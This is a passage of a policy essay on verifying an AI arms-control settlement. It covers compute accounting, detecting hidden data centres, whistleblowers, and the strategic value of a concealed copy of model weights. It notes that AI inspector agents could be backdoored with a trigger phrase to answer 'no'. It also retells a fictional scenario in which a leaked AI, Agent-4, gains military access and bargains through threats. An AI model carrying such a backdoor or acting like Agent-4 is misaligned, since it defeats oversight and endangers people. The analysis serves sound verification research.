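$$10^5 \times 10^{15} \times (3.2 \times 10^7) = 3.2 \times 10^{27}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

If inspectors can only estimate the total to within 5%, the uncertainty is $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ operations, enough to train GPT-4 eight times. A real estimate might be less accurate, because chips often wait for data. Baker and colleagues list estimating a job's best achievable efficiency as an unsolved research problem. For years before anyone installed sensors, inspectors would have only electricity bills and the owner's logs.

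The South African uranium balance also had a large uncertainty, but inspectors could still remeasure the tails, the depleted uranium left over from enrichment. Chip-hours leave no such material, so if the account for 2025 has a 5% gap, inspectors can't go back and measure what the chips did.

Inspectors also have to convert the gap into a number of weapons or models. Cochran assumed that South Africa's simple design needed up to 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and that a more advanced one would need about a quarter as much U-235. Physics limits how far a bomb designer can reduce the uranium needed, but the computation needed for an AI model of a given ability keeps falling, and nobody knows a lower limit.

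But the biggest weakness is that storing a copy of a model uses no chip-hours. If the accounts balanced perfectly, they would show that the declared chips had neither trained a secret model nor run a supposedly deleted one, but the party could still have kept the deleted model on a drive. Uranium can't be copied. Bloomberg's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024) relays a minister's statement that the country still has a stockpile, which it has declared to the IAEA. Inspectors can weigh that uranium every year, but checking a stored model would not reveal a second copy.

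### Records, access and motive

AI companies keep far more detailed records than the South African plant did. A training log may record the model's error at every step, along with hardware faults and the messages of engineers trying to fix them. Faking all of this consistently would be a lot of work, though AI systems can now do much of the writing. Digital files also have no ink that inspectors could test for age. An owner could solve this in advance by regularly publishing a hash of its logs, which would show that the logs existed when the hash was published. Records outside the owner's control, such as chip invoices, would also help. However, a genuine training log doesn't show whether anyone later copied the weights.

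Governments that might one day negotiate dismantlement should therefore tell their companies to keep these records now, and to delete nothing until inspectors arrive. MIRI's draft already forbids parties to destroy chips unsupervised. But detailed logs can help someone train the model again, so the parties would eventually want to destroy the logs too. Burning truckloads of paper was imperfect evidence that no copies remained, and deleting files would be even weaker evidence.

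South Africa invited the IAEA to visit "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason", as Stumpf put it. Similar access to an AI programme would help inspectors find undeclared data centres and question staff, but they could miss a copied model even more easily than they missed the test shaft. Inspectors who could open every file might also steal the model's weights. South Africa managed a similar risk by limiting who saw its weapon designs, which was practical because two people could check the papers by hand.

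Motive may be the hardest condition to meet. Stumpf explains that the threat to South Africa had eased by the late 1980s, so the devices had become a liability, and that political reform made joining the treaty worthwhile. Saddam's wish to end UN sanctions conflicted with his wish for Iran to think he might still have weapons.

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that China would join an AI agreement only for a comparative advantage, and would cheat. It also argues that neither GPU-hours (time on AI chips) nor weights can be inspected or capped. This is largely right about weights, but the paper's own alternative, strict control of chip exports, would work only if governments could keep track of chips. Its doubt about China's motives is more serious. South Africa gave up its nuclear devices after deciding that it no longer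 needed them. Rival powers would have to decide the same about their national models while still seeing each other as a threat, so the joint successor would have to give each power enough of what that power was giving up.

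## Searching for what was never declared

Inspectors could audit South Africa's enrichment plants because South Africa had told them where the plants were. An undeclared AI system could be a running model, which needs chips, electricity, cooling and staff, or a file of weights on a drive in a safe, which needs none of these. Satellites and power meters can't detect the stored file, so inspectors will probably find it only if somebody who knows about it talks.

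### Looking for a building full of chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group maps data centres, lists three features that stand out in satellite images: cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. Infrared images can also help, because a data centre whose chips run constantly may stay at nearly the same temperature day and night. But Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds, so the images mainly help inspectors decide which sites to visit.

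*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates the size below which each search method stops working. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and fits in about 2,000 square metres. It would normally shed its heat through cooling towers or a large chiller plant, which is unusual for such a small building. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of 18,500 square metres or less have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

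The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single program for classifying satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four buildings is little evidence, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that intelligence agencies may do better. But they also assume that nobody is hiding the site. If a state is concealing its data centres, they can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

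The table compares their findings with how long each site would take to train a model, at $10^{15}$ operations a second per chip.

| H100-equivalents | Signs visible from outside | Time to reach MIRI's $10^{24}$ FLOP limit | Time to reach the flagship's $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very large cooling plant, difficult to conceal | 3 hours | 58 days |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 28 hours | 19 months |
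| 1,000 | Chillers like a hospital's | 12 days | 16 years |
| 100 | Ordinary air conditioners | 4 months | 160 years |

Satellites would therefore have a fair chance of finding a single site that could train a new flagship model within two years, but little chance of finding one that could break MIRI's limit. Running a copy of an existing model takes far less power. The 1.05-terabyte model fits on sixteen H100s, which draw about 22 kilowatts with cooling, too little for any of these methods to detect.

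### Electricity and purchases

A data centre draws nearly the same power at midnight as at noon, unlike most commercial buildings. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, so a steady load above 10 megawatts only makes a building a candidate. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide. A 100-kilowatt load doesn't help narrow the search, because millions of businesses use that much.

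Investigators also need the electricity records, which a cheating government would control. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests obtaining grid data through espionage, but notes that a state could put its data centre inside a power station.

Purchases of chips and cooling equipment leave records. Wasil and colleagues propose checking customs records for regions that import more chips than their declared sites need, and having banks flag large orders. A cheater could respond by using shell companies, older chips or chips made at home. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes combining many weak signs, such as building permits, job advertisements, grid connection requests and water use, in one network, as banks do to find money laundering. This is a good idea because a government that hides its chip orders may fail to hide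 its orders for cooling equipment. However, most of the databases the paper names are American, and China would have to open similar records for the search to work equally well in both countries.

Intercepted messages could in principle expose a site of any size. Koopmanschap and Barten didn't estimate a size limit for this method, because its success depends on how careful the people at the site are.

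### Hiding a data centre under the sea

Wasil and colleagues mention two ways to hide a data centre's heat from satellites: building underground and pumping the heat into a large body of water. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined an extreme version, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. If it releases heat at a rate $P$ into a current of speed $v$, across a width $w$ and a depth $d$, the water warms by

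$$\Delta T = \frac{P}{C\,v\,w\,d} = \frac{200 \times 10^6}{(4 \times 10^6) \times 0.17 \times 100 \times 10} \approx 0.3\,^{\circ}\mathrm{C},$$

where $C$ is the heat that warms a cubic metre of seawater by one degree. The sea surface varies naturally by 0.3 to 0.5 degrees, and coastal currents are usually faster than the 0.17 metres a second assumed here, so a thermal satellite would probably miss the cluster.

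Underwater microphones might do slightly better, because electrical transformers hum at a steady 100 or 120 hertz. Teague and colleagues estimate that a microphone would have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres, which usually means inside the suspected country's territorial waters. Ships and wind farms also hum at these frequencies.

Building and repairing an undersea cluster would be much harder to hide than running it. Only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and satellites can track them. Large training runs also need frequent repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to hide a data centre in a mine or an ordinary industrial building. Intelligence agencies already have geophysical methods for detecting underground construction, but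 a data centre disguised as a factory needs no unusual construction.

### Visits at short notice

Inspectors have to get inside a site to confirm a suspicion about it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that international nuclear inspectors look for secret sites using voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies and their own limited information. Inspectors looking for AI systems would probably depend on such tips too, although a tip from a rival's agency can be wrong, as Curveball's story about Iraqi laboratories was.

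Short-notice inspections work well against data centres because the equipment is hard to remove quickly. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 servers weighing about 130 kilograms each, or more than 160 tonnes in total, and the cooling plant and substation would remain even if the servers were gone. But someone can carry out a copy of the model weights on a pocket-sized drive while the inspectors are still at the gate.

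### Whistleblowers and interviews

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* notes that the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know a secret. If each of $n$ people independently has a probability $p$ of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year ($p$ = 1%), a hidden data centre with 300 informed staff would have a 95% chance of exposure within a year. A drive in a safe, known to two officers, would have a 2% chance. Both chances would be lower if the state chose these people for loyalty.

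Rewards might raise $p$. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. After three insiders reported that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money, the bank settled for $415 million and the insiders received $83 million. An AI agreement wouldn't produce fines on that scale, so the parties would need to set aside money for rewards in advance, and probably offer informants and their families a new home abroad.

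The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection among four ways to check AI developers, so that employees can credibly vouch for their employers' claims. Protecting someone from an employer is much easier than protecting her from a government that regards her report as treason. The agreement should require each party to make such reports legal, but a state that cheats on deleting its models may well ignore that clause too.

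A government could also stop its staff from contacting inspectors. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person interviews. If inspectors interview everyone on a list, an informant doesn't have to draw attention to herself by asking for a meeting.

Interviews are also more useful for finding secret data centres than for finding stored copies. Staff at a secret data centre have to account for months of work, and inspectors can compare their stories. An officer with a drive in his safe only has to say that he knows of no undeclared copies, which leaves little for anyone to contradict. Baker and colleagues mention better lie detectors as a possible aid, but warn that governments could abuse them.

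### When somebody uses the hidden model

A hidden model might be discovered if it does something that the joint successor and the public models can't. Dodge and Hochberg describe a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's Claude Code to carry out 80% to 90% of an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. Anthropic could see this because the attackers were using its service. If they had run a model on their own chips, the victims would have seen only the intrusions and had to guess whether a banned model was behind them.

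### What clean checks are worth

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is cheating. It has two checks, perhaps a satellite search and a round of interviews. Each would catch a cheater half the time and never accuses an honest state. If $h$ is the initial probability of cheating and $m$ is the chance that a cheater passes every check, then after clean results

$$P(\text{cheating} \mid \text{all clean}) = \frac{hm}{hm + (1-h)}.$$

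If the checks are independent, $m$ is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, and the probability of cheating falls from 30% to about 10%. If whatever defeats one check also defeats the other, $m$ stays at 0.5 and the probability falls only to 18%, as it would with a single check.

Most real cases lie between these two. Suppose one cheater in five uses a method that no check can detect, such as hiding a drive in a safe that only two loyal officers know about. Each check still catches half of all cheaters, and the checks are independent for the four fifths who use detectable methods.

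| Clean checks | All independent | One cheater in five evades every check | All fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 10% | 12% | 18% |
| 3 | 5% | 9% | 18% |
| 6 | 0.7% | 8% | 18% |

Six independent checks bring the probability of cheating below 1%. In the middle column, the probability never falls below about 8%, even with a hundred checks. After six checks, the parties would do better to add one that could reach the remaining fifth than another of the same kind.

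Baker and colleagues call their six layers of verification "largely independent", which looks reasonable for hidden data centres, since a state that keeps its chips away from a network tap may still be exposed by one of its engineers. The layers are less independent when the state hides a stored copy of a model. The copy sends no traffic and uses no power, so all three technical layers miss it. If only two officers know about it, whistleblowing, interviews and spying all depend on those two, and all three fail if both stay silent.

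More checks also mean more false alarms. If each of six independent checks falsely flags an honest state 5% of the time, the state has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm per round.

### AI inspectors

Human inspectors can't read all of a company's records, and the company may not want them to. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "whole-lab inspections", in which inspectors get read-only access to a company's records and may use AI agents to search them for possible violations. It argues that this would make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide.

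The parties could let such an agent report only yes or no, then erase its memory. Each answer would reveal at most one bit, so a thousand answers would reveal at most 125 bytes, about two lines of text, compared with the model's 1.05 terabytes. This would protect the owner's secrets far better than letting foreign experts read the files.

The parties also have to agree on who builds the agent. AI Frontiers would allow inspectors to use the company's own agents, but then the accused party would supply the inspector. An agent from the rival might report violations that never happened. Either side could also train the agent to behave normally until it sees a particular phrase, and then answer "no". Publishing the agent's weights wouldn't solve this, because nobody can reliably find such a trigger by reading them.

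It might be better for each side to build its own agent and run both on the same records in a sealed room. Human inspectors would then check any documents on which the agents disagree. There could be many of these, because an agent that reads ten million documents and wrongly flags one in ten thousand produces a thousand false alarms. A reader of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* raised this objection to using agents to detect forbidden work, arguing that a cheater could point to the many false alarms to persuade inspectors to disregard a real violation.

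AI agents can also read only what someone has written down and handed over. They might notice that a hundred servers had disappeared from an inventory or that an engineer had stopped sending messages for six months. But if an engineer copied the weights before the agreement and left no record of it, the agents would have nothing to read about the copy.

Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This would help verify claims such as "we ran this approved model", but not the claim that no other copy exists.

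### Would Beijing cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argue that China wants AI arms control partly because it "intends to cheat". They say American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They also say China is behind in several critical areas and would gain from slowing everyone down. They compare this with German rearmament under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet behaviour during the Cold War.

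The contrast between the two legal systems is a concern, since Chinese courts are unlikely to enforce a treaty against the Party. But Dodge and Hochberg say that Germany's violations were known at the time and that other countries lacked the will to respond. Better inspections wouldn't have given them that will. The section in which Dodge and Hochberg call verification "almost impossible" doesn't consider any particular method of inspection, and an AI model largely wrote it, according to their closing note. Their claim is much too strong for a data centre with 100,000 chips.

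A reader who shares their suspicion might start from a 90% chance of cheating instead of 30%. Six fully independent checks that found nothing would lower that to 12%. If one cheater in five can evade every check, the same six checks would lower it only to about 65%. People who disagree about Beijing's intentions could therefore come to agree about large data centres, where good checks are possible, and still disagree about hidden copies.

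In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo responds to such doubts by arguing that verification would let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other. It would combine technical tools with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. Amodo works on such tools, so it has an interest in the answer. *Local detours on a narrow path* concedes that Chinese regulators can lack the independence to uphold even national law, but points out that the IAEA already carries out inspections in China alongside Chinese agencies. However, China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state and chose which civilian sites to offer, so these inspections show only that Beijing can work with foreign inspectors at sites it has picked.

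Some of the replies come from Chinese and American researchers working together. In a November 2026 paper, Shih and colleagues describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and discuss how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. They say that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. Their work suggests that experts from both countries can agree on what a convincing check would look like, but it doesn't bind either government or show that either would comply.

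The United States and the Soviet Union developed nuclear verification methods together, a precedent cited in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025). In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country measured the size of a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Two governments could run a similar test in which each hides a small data centre in its own country and the other searches for it. The results would replace some of the guesses about detection rates with measurements.

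Even with good measurements, the governments would have to decide how much doubt to accept. In the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year and Moscow offered three. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to tolerate, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have required intrusive inspections.

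## Whether one hidden copy would matter

Inspectors can't rule out a hidden copy of a model's weights, so the parties have to decide whether they could tolerate one. American officials faced a similar choice over hidden missiles in the 1980s and based their decision on how useful a hidden missile would be.

### The test of effective verification

In the 1970s the United States called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if it was confident of detecting any militarily significant violation in time to respond. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, explains that Ronald Reagan's officials wanted a stricter standard, which they called "effective verification". They expected the Soviet Union to break treaties even where it gained no military advantage, and they wanted to detect those violations too.

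Woolf notes that the two standards were much alike in practice, especially when officials had to defend a treaty before the Senate. Paul Nitze, who led the American delegation when the INF talks began in 1981, defended the treaty at the National Press Club a week after the signing. His speech is in a declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). Nitze wanted to be sure that the other side had not exceeded the treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way" and that Washington would know in time to respond if it did.

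Nitze conceded that the Soviet Union might still hide a missile. Only inspections at any place and time, with no right of refusal, offered any hope of preventing that, and the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same right on its soil. He accepted the risk because the Soviet Union could not test a hidden missile, train troops to use it or maintain its bases without the Americans noticing, so the missile would lose its value.

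According to a New York newspaper report in the same CIA file, the Soviet Union declared 650 SS-20s, while the CIA and the State Department estimated 700 and the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated 1,000 to 1,200. If the Pentagon's agency was right, the Soviet Union had left at least 350 missiles out of its declaration, more than half the number it declared. The Senate still approved the treaty in May 1988.

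A 1985 study by Allan Krass for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, concluded that detecting militarily significant violations in time was the only workable standard. Krass also thought that arguments about verification are often really about military doctrine. People who see value in even a slight superiority want stricter checks than people who think a small advantage means little between heavily armed rivals.

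### Nitze's reasons and a file on a drive

None of Nitze's reasons applies to a model's weights. The owner can test a hidden model in private on one server, needs no troops to operate it, and can house it in any room with enough power. The weights also don't deteriorate.

It is hard to say which hidden models would be militarily significant. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes before they happen. Officials in 1988 knew what an SS-20 missile could do, even though they disagreed about how many existed.

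If one hidden copy is tolerable, it must be for other reasons. The copy needs chips to run, and the joint successor can have far more of them. The copy also stays the same while the successor improves.

### 125 copies against half a million

Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has

$$8 \times 141 = 1{,}128\ \text{gigabytes}.$$

The 1.05-terabyte flagship model barely fits on eight H200s, leaving 78 gigabytes for its working memory. A power with 1,000 hidden H200s could therefore run at most $1{,}000 / 8 = 125$ copies at once without compressing the weights. Suppose the joint successor is the same size and runs on 4 million such chips, a fifth of the world's stock of H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. It would have 500,000 copies running, or 4,000 for each hidden copy.

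The last column of the table shows how long the same chips would take to retrain the flagship from scratch, assuming each chip performs $10^{15}$ operations a second and all the chips run together.

| Chips under the cheating power's control | Copies of the flagship running at once | Successor's copies for each hidden one | Time to train the flagship again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 500,000 | 2,000 years |
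| 1,000 | 125 | 4,000 | 16 years |
| 100,000 | 12,500 | 40 | 58 days |
| 1,000,000 | 125,000 | 4 | 6 days |

One loaded copy can work on several tasks at a time. If each task needs 5 gigabytes of working memory, a server can handle 15 of them, and 125 servers can handle about 1,900. The successor's servers gain in the same way, so the ratio doesn't change.

The ratio depends on how many chips the cheating power has, and hardly at all on how many copies of the file it keeps. If dark compute reached the 5% ceiling that agencies hope for in the AI Futures Project's story, which would be a million chips on the 2025 figures, the successor's advantage would fall to four to one.

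MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that the risk depends more on the absolute number of unmonitored chips than on their share of the total. Which measure is better depends on the threat. In a long economic or scientific competition, 125 copies would hardly matter against half a million, but they might be enough for a single attack on a hospital network, however many the successor had.

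The comparison also assumes that the hidden copy can't run on declared chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest that if controls covered the vast majority of the world's AI chips, the parties could bar those chips from running a particular model. Without such controls, the owner could load the old flagship onto some of the chips meant for its successor.

A single copy may not need hidden hardware either. One eight-chip H200 server is too small to require monitoring under MIRI's draft. Running one operation on 125 such servers would break the rule, but each server would look legal to an inspector who saw it alone.

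### A model that stands still

Suppose that leading models have been gaining 15 points a year on some index of general ability, and that the hidden flagship, perhaps a private model that nobody outside the company ever used, starts 5 points ahead of the joint successor. If the owner doesn't train it further, the successor catches up after

$$t = \frac{a}{g} = \frac{5}{15}\ \text{years},$$

or four months, where $a$ is the flagship's initial lead and $g$ is the successor's yearly gain. After three years the successor is 40 points ahead.

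That assumes the settlement lets the successor improve as fast as models did during the race. If the parties agree to a quarter of that speed, the successor needs 16 months to catch up and is only about 6 points ahead after three years. If they stop progress altogether, the hidden flagship stays ahead permanently.

Slowing AI down makes a hidden copy of an old model more valuable, so the settlement's two aims conflict. MIRI wants a halt that could last decades, but its draft avoids much of this problem by letting everyone keep today's models. Its researchers assume that nobody has yet trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. They concede that once such a model exists, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would require more invasive checks.

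In 2002 the United States based its approach to a whole treaty on the idea that a violation can be harmless. The Moscow Treaty limited American and Russian strategic warheads, and Woolf reports that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld saw no need for detailed verification in it. He argued that neither country had an interest in evading the limits and that Washington no longer planned its forces around Russia. If the joint successor became far more capable than national models, governments might come to see a hidden one as harmless too. But Rumsfeld's argument depended on good relations, and by 2013 Washington was accusing Moscow of breaking the INF Treaty.

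### Attacks that need only a few copies

An attacker can choose among many targets and needs only one success. If a hidden copy attacks 10,000 organisations and has a 0.1% chance of breaking into each, it is almost certain to succeed somewhere. If the successor has already repaired enough software to cut the chance at each target a hundredfold, to 0.001%, the chance of any success falls to about 10%.

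With its extra compute, the successor could use 4,000 times as many copies to search the same programs for flaws, and software companies could give it source code that the attacker may not have. It would probably find most of the flaws first. Organisations would then have to install the repairs, which can take a hospital or a water company months. MIRI's researchers think defenders might eventually be able to harden all critical infrastructure against AI attacks, but that models will probably be able to attack it before the repairs are finished.

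They give biological weapons as a possible example of an offence-dominant technology, meaning one in which attacking takes far fewer resources than defending. Finding a software flaw and finding its repair are similar work, but defending against a biological weapon takes more than designing a vaccine. A defender with 4,000 times the compute would still have to manufacture doses and persuade people to take them.

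The commentary on the AI Futures Project's story considers the balance between offence and defence separately for each field, such as biology, hacking or persuasion. An attacker can concentrate on whichever field favours offence. The successor could be ahead on average and still fail to protect people from the kind of attack its rival chose.

However, a great power with a hidden copy already had intelligence officers, hackers and biologists before the agreement. Rival states have been able to attack each other's computers and people for decades, but they have mostly held back from the worst attacks because the victim might retaliate. A hidden model doesn't change that unless it makes the attacker harder to identify. The copy lets the state's own experts work faster and on a larger scale. A terrorist group that stole it would gain much more, because such a group has few experts and may not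 fear retaliation.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a cheating party needs to turn what it kept into a decisive capability. The term comes from nuclear policy, where it usually means the time a state needs to make enough uranium or plutonium for one bomb. Nitze's test then becomes an inequality:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{breakout}}.$$

A copy of the weights shortens breakout because a power that keeps the flagship doesn't have to repeat the $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations that went into it. By the table's figures, this saves only six days for a power that can seize a million chips, plus the time it would take to prepare the data. For a power with 1,000 chips, it saves 16 years.

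A hidden copy therefore matters most under an agreement that has removed most of the chips. MIRI's researchers estimate that if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the capacity to develop superintelligence, which would give others ample time to intervene. But a country that had kept a flagship model's weights would not have to wait ten years for an advanced model, because it could start by running that one on a single server. The researchers chose to leave the chips in place under inspection, and they acknowledge the objection that this makes breakout faster.

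Running an old model doesn't yet give its owner a decisive capability, so the owner would probably want to improve it. Further training with 1% of the compute used to train the flagship takes $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which 1,000 linked chips could do in 58 days. The owner could also use the copy to write training data for a new model and look for more efficient ways to train it.

Cheaper training could shorten breakout a great deal. The compute needed to reach a given ability has fallen about threefold a year, according to the research that MIRI's draft cites. If that continued, a power with 1,000 hidden chips and no copy at all could wait $w$ years and then train a model as good as the flagship, taking in total

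$$T = w + \frac{16}{3^{w}}\ \text{years}.$$

The best choice is to wait about 2.6 years, which cuts the total from 16 years to about three and a half. MIRI's proposed ban on AI research is meant to stop these gains, but a hidden copy could do some of the research with very few people for inspectors to interview. It would still need chips for its experiments.

The response time in the inequality has been long in the past. The United States began raising concerns about the 9M729 missile with Russia in 2013 and called a meeting of the INF Treaty's dispute commission in October 2016. The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States had detected the violation long before that meeting, but Russia denied it and went on to deploy several battalions with the missile. The United States left the treaty in 2019. A six-year response would be far too slow against a power that had kept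 the flagship and could train it further in 58 days.

Woolf separates whether a treaty is verifiable from whether anyone could or would respond to a violation. Many American analysts in the 1970s and 1980s opposed arms treaties because they expected Washington to see Soviet violations and do nothing. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, proposes that states build an incomplete verification system early, with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly once governments want to.

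### A copy that acts for itself

A hidden copy of a model does nothing until somebody runs it. If the model has goals of its own, running it might endanger everyone, including the government that kept it.

In the AI Futures Project's story, Agent-4 offers itself to the leaders of several dozen countries after its weights leak. More than a dozen governments refuse American inspections and begin using it, and it gains access to military software in many of those countries. Even so, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of taking over at only 10%. They expect the United States to use its greater compute to build a model that outclasses them, so they bargain before that happens. They threaten to use the weapons they control and end up with three quarters of outer space, although they would probably have lost a war.

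The story is fiction and its 10% is a guess. According to its commentary, the two AIs would have won with more time by concentrating on whatever favoured offence. But ordinary states could plausibly bargain this way too. A weaker party that can do enough damage may get a better deal than its strength would suggest, and a power with a hidden copy might try the same.

The commentary also notes that an AI that defers to people on important decisions acts more slowly than one that doesn't. The joint successor would have to defer to two governments that distrust each other. Even if it were much more capable than the hidden copy, it could spend the first days of a crisis waiting for their permission to act.

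An owner that distrusts its own model has a good reason to delete every copy. This might be the easiest case for rival powers to settle, because if both believed that their national models were dangerous to whoever ran them, each would expect the other to want its copies gone.

### Where the views divide

Baker, who is among the more optimistic writers, studied three types of nuclear arms control agreement. He concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI rules would shrink to levels that nuclear arms control has successfully managed. His conclusion applies especially to AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips, and much less to one stored model that runs on eight chips.

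MIRI's researchers worry less about a rival gaining an advantage than about anyone building superintelligence. They think a hidden copy of a present-day model is tolerable, but a single project using one to reach superintelligence would threaten everyone, whichever country ran it. They add that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project succeeds despite the agreement against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

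Dodge and Hochberg, who expect Beijing to cheat, are concerned with the kind of advantage that MIRI's researchers set aside. If one country's gain is the other's loss, a flagship model hidden by China matters even if it never improves. This resembles the view Krass associated with the Reagan administration, that even marginal superiority has value.

People disagree about whether one hidden copy would matter mostly because they differ on whether an existing model could do catastrophic harm just by running, how quickly defenders could use the successor's greater compute, and how much progress the settlement should allow. Better inspectors would not resolve the disagreement, because none of these questions has much to do with inspection.

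### Suspicion without a copy

A hidden copy can damage the settlement even if it doesn't exist. Let $h$ be the probability, in one government's view, that its rival has kept a copy. Let $L$ be what the government would lose by being the only one without a copy, $d$ the chance that inspectors would catch it if it kept one, and $P$ the penalty. Keeping a copy as insurance is worthwhile if

$$hL > dP.$$

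If being the only side without a copy would be as bad as being caught with one, and the chance of being caught is 10%, a government should keep a copy as soon as it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that its rival has one. The rival can make the same calculation. Both then keep copies, and each is right to suspect the other, although neither wanted to cheat at the start.

MIRI's researchers expect something similar with chips. They think China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding some, and that this could undermine the whole agreement.

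Governments can try to raise $d$, but it will stay low for a file in a safe. Lowering $L$ looks more promising. If the successor's lead cut the loss to a tenth of the penalty, a government facing the same 10% chance of detection would have no reason to keep a copy, even if it were certain its rival had one.

### Dai's argument that withholding doesn't pay

Dai proposed another way to remove the incentive. When a reader objected that one AI has to hand over its resources first and might lose them, Dai answered that the two could program their joint machine to carry out the cooperative plan only if both transfer their resources. If either fails to, the machine acts exactly as the other would have acted. Neither AI can then be worse off for complying or gain by holding back.

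Other participants in the discussion worked out the mathematics for two players. Each player names a joint plan and a fallback in case the other names a different plan. An agreement can hold as long as it gives each player at least its security level, the most it could guarantee itself whatever the other did, because a player who deviates triggers the fallback and gets no more than that.

A joint successor could therefore work for whichever rival power had kept its promise. If a government refused to hand over its data centres, the successor would advise and defend that government's rival.

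But the successor can do this only if it knows who has withheld something. Dai's machine reacts to a failed transfer. If a party keeps its chips or buildings, the transfer fails, and the other party can see that it still has them. But a party can hand over its weights and keep a copy. The transfer then succeeds, and the machine carries out the cooperative plan despite the hidden copy.

Let $u$ be what a party gets from cooperation, $v$ the lower amount it gets if the successor turns against it, $b$ the extra benefit of a secret copy, and $q$ the probability that the successor learns of the copy. Withholding pays if

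$$(1-q)(u+b) + qv > u, \quad\text{which means}\quad q < \frac{b}{b + (u - v)}.$$

In Dai's setting the chance of discovery, $q$, is 1, so a party never gains by withholding a copy. If $q$ is zero, it always gains, however severe the punishment. For values in between, the answer depends on how much the copy is worth. If the party loses 100 when its cheating is discovered and the secret copy is worth 50, $q$ has to exceed 33% to deter withholding. If the copy is worth only 5, a $q$ of about 5% is enough.

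If two officers know about a drive and each has a 1% chance a year of exposing it, the chance of discovery reaches 5% in under three years and 33% in about 20 years. Dai's arrangement could therefore deter a party from keeping a nearly worthless copy but would do little to deter it from keeping a valuable one.

### Four ways to lower the stakes

The most useful response is probably for the parties to build and deploy the successor some time before they delete their national models. In the earlier example, a year at full speed would put the successor 10 points ahead of the best hidden flagship. It could use that year to find and repair flaws in important software, which would lower both the value of a secret copy and the loss from not having one. However, the old models would remain in use for another year, when either side could still back out, and the parties would have to trust a powerful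 new system before they knew how it behaves. MIRI's researchers would reject the idea because it advances AI in order to make the old systems obsolete.

The parties could also allow declared reserves. Each would keep one sealed copy of its old model in a vault that the other side's guards watch, as insurance in case the settlement collapses. Smallpox offers a precedent. The United States and Russia each keep a declared stock of the virus, in one laboratory per country, although no one has caught the disease naturally since the 1970s. (In 2014 staff also came across forgotten vials in an American government laboratory near Washington, so a declared reserve doesn't guarantee that nothing else exists.)

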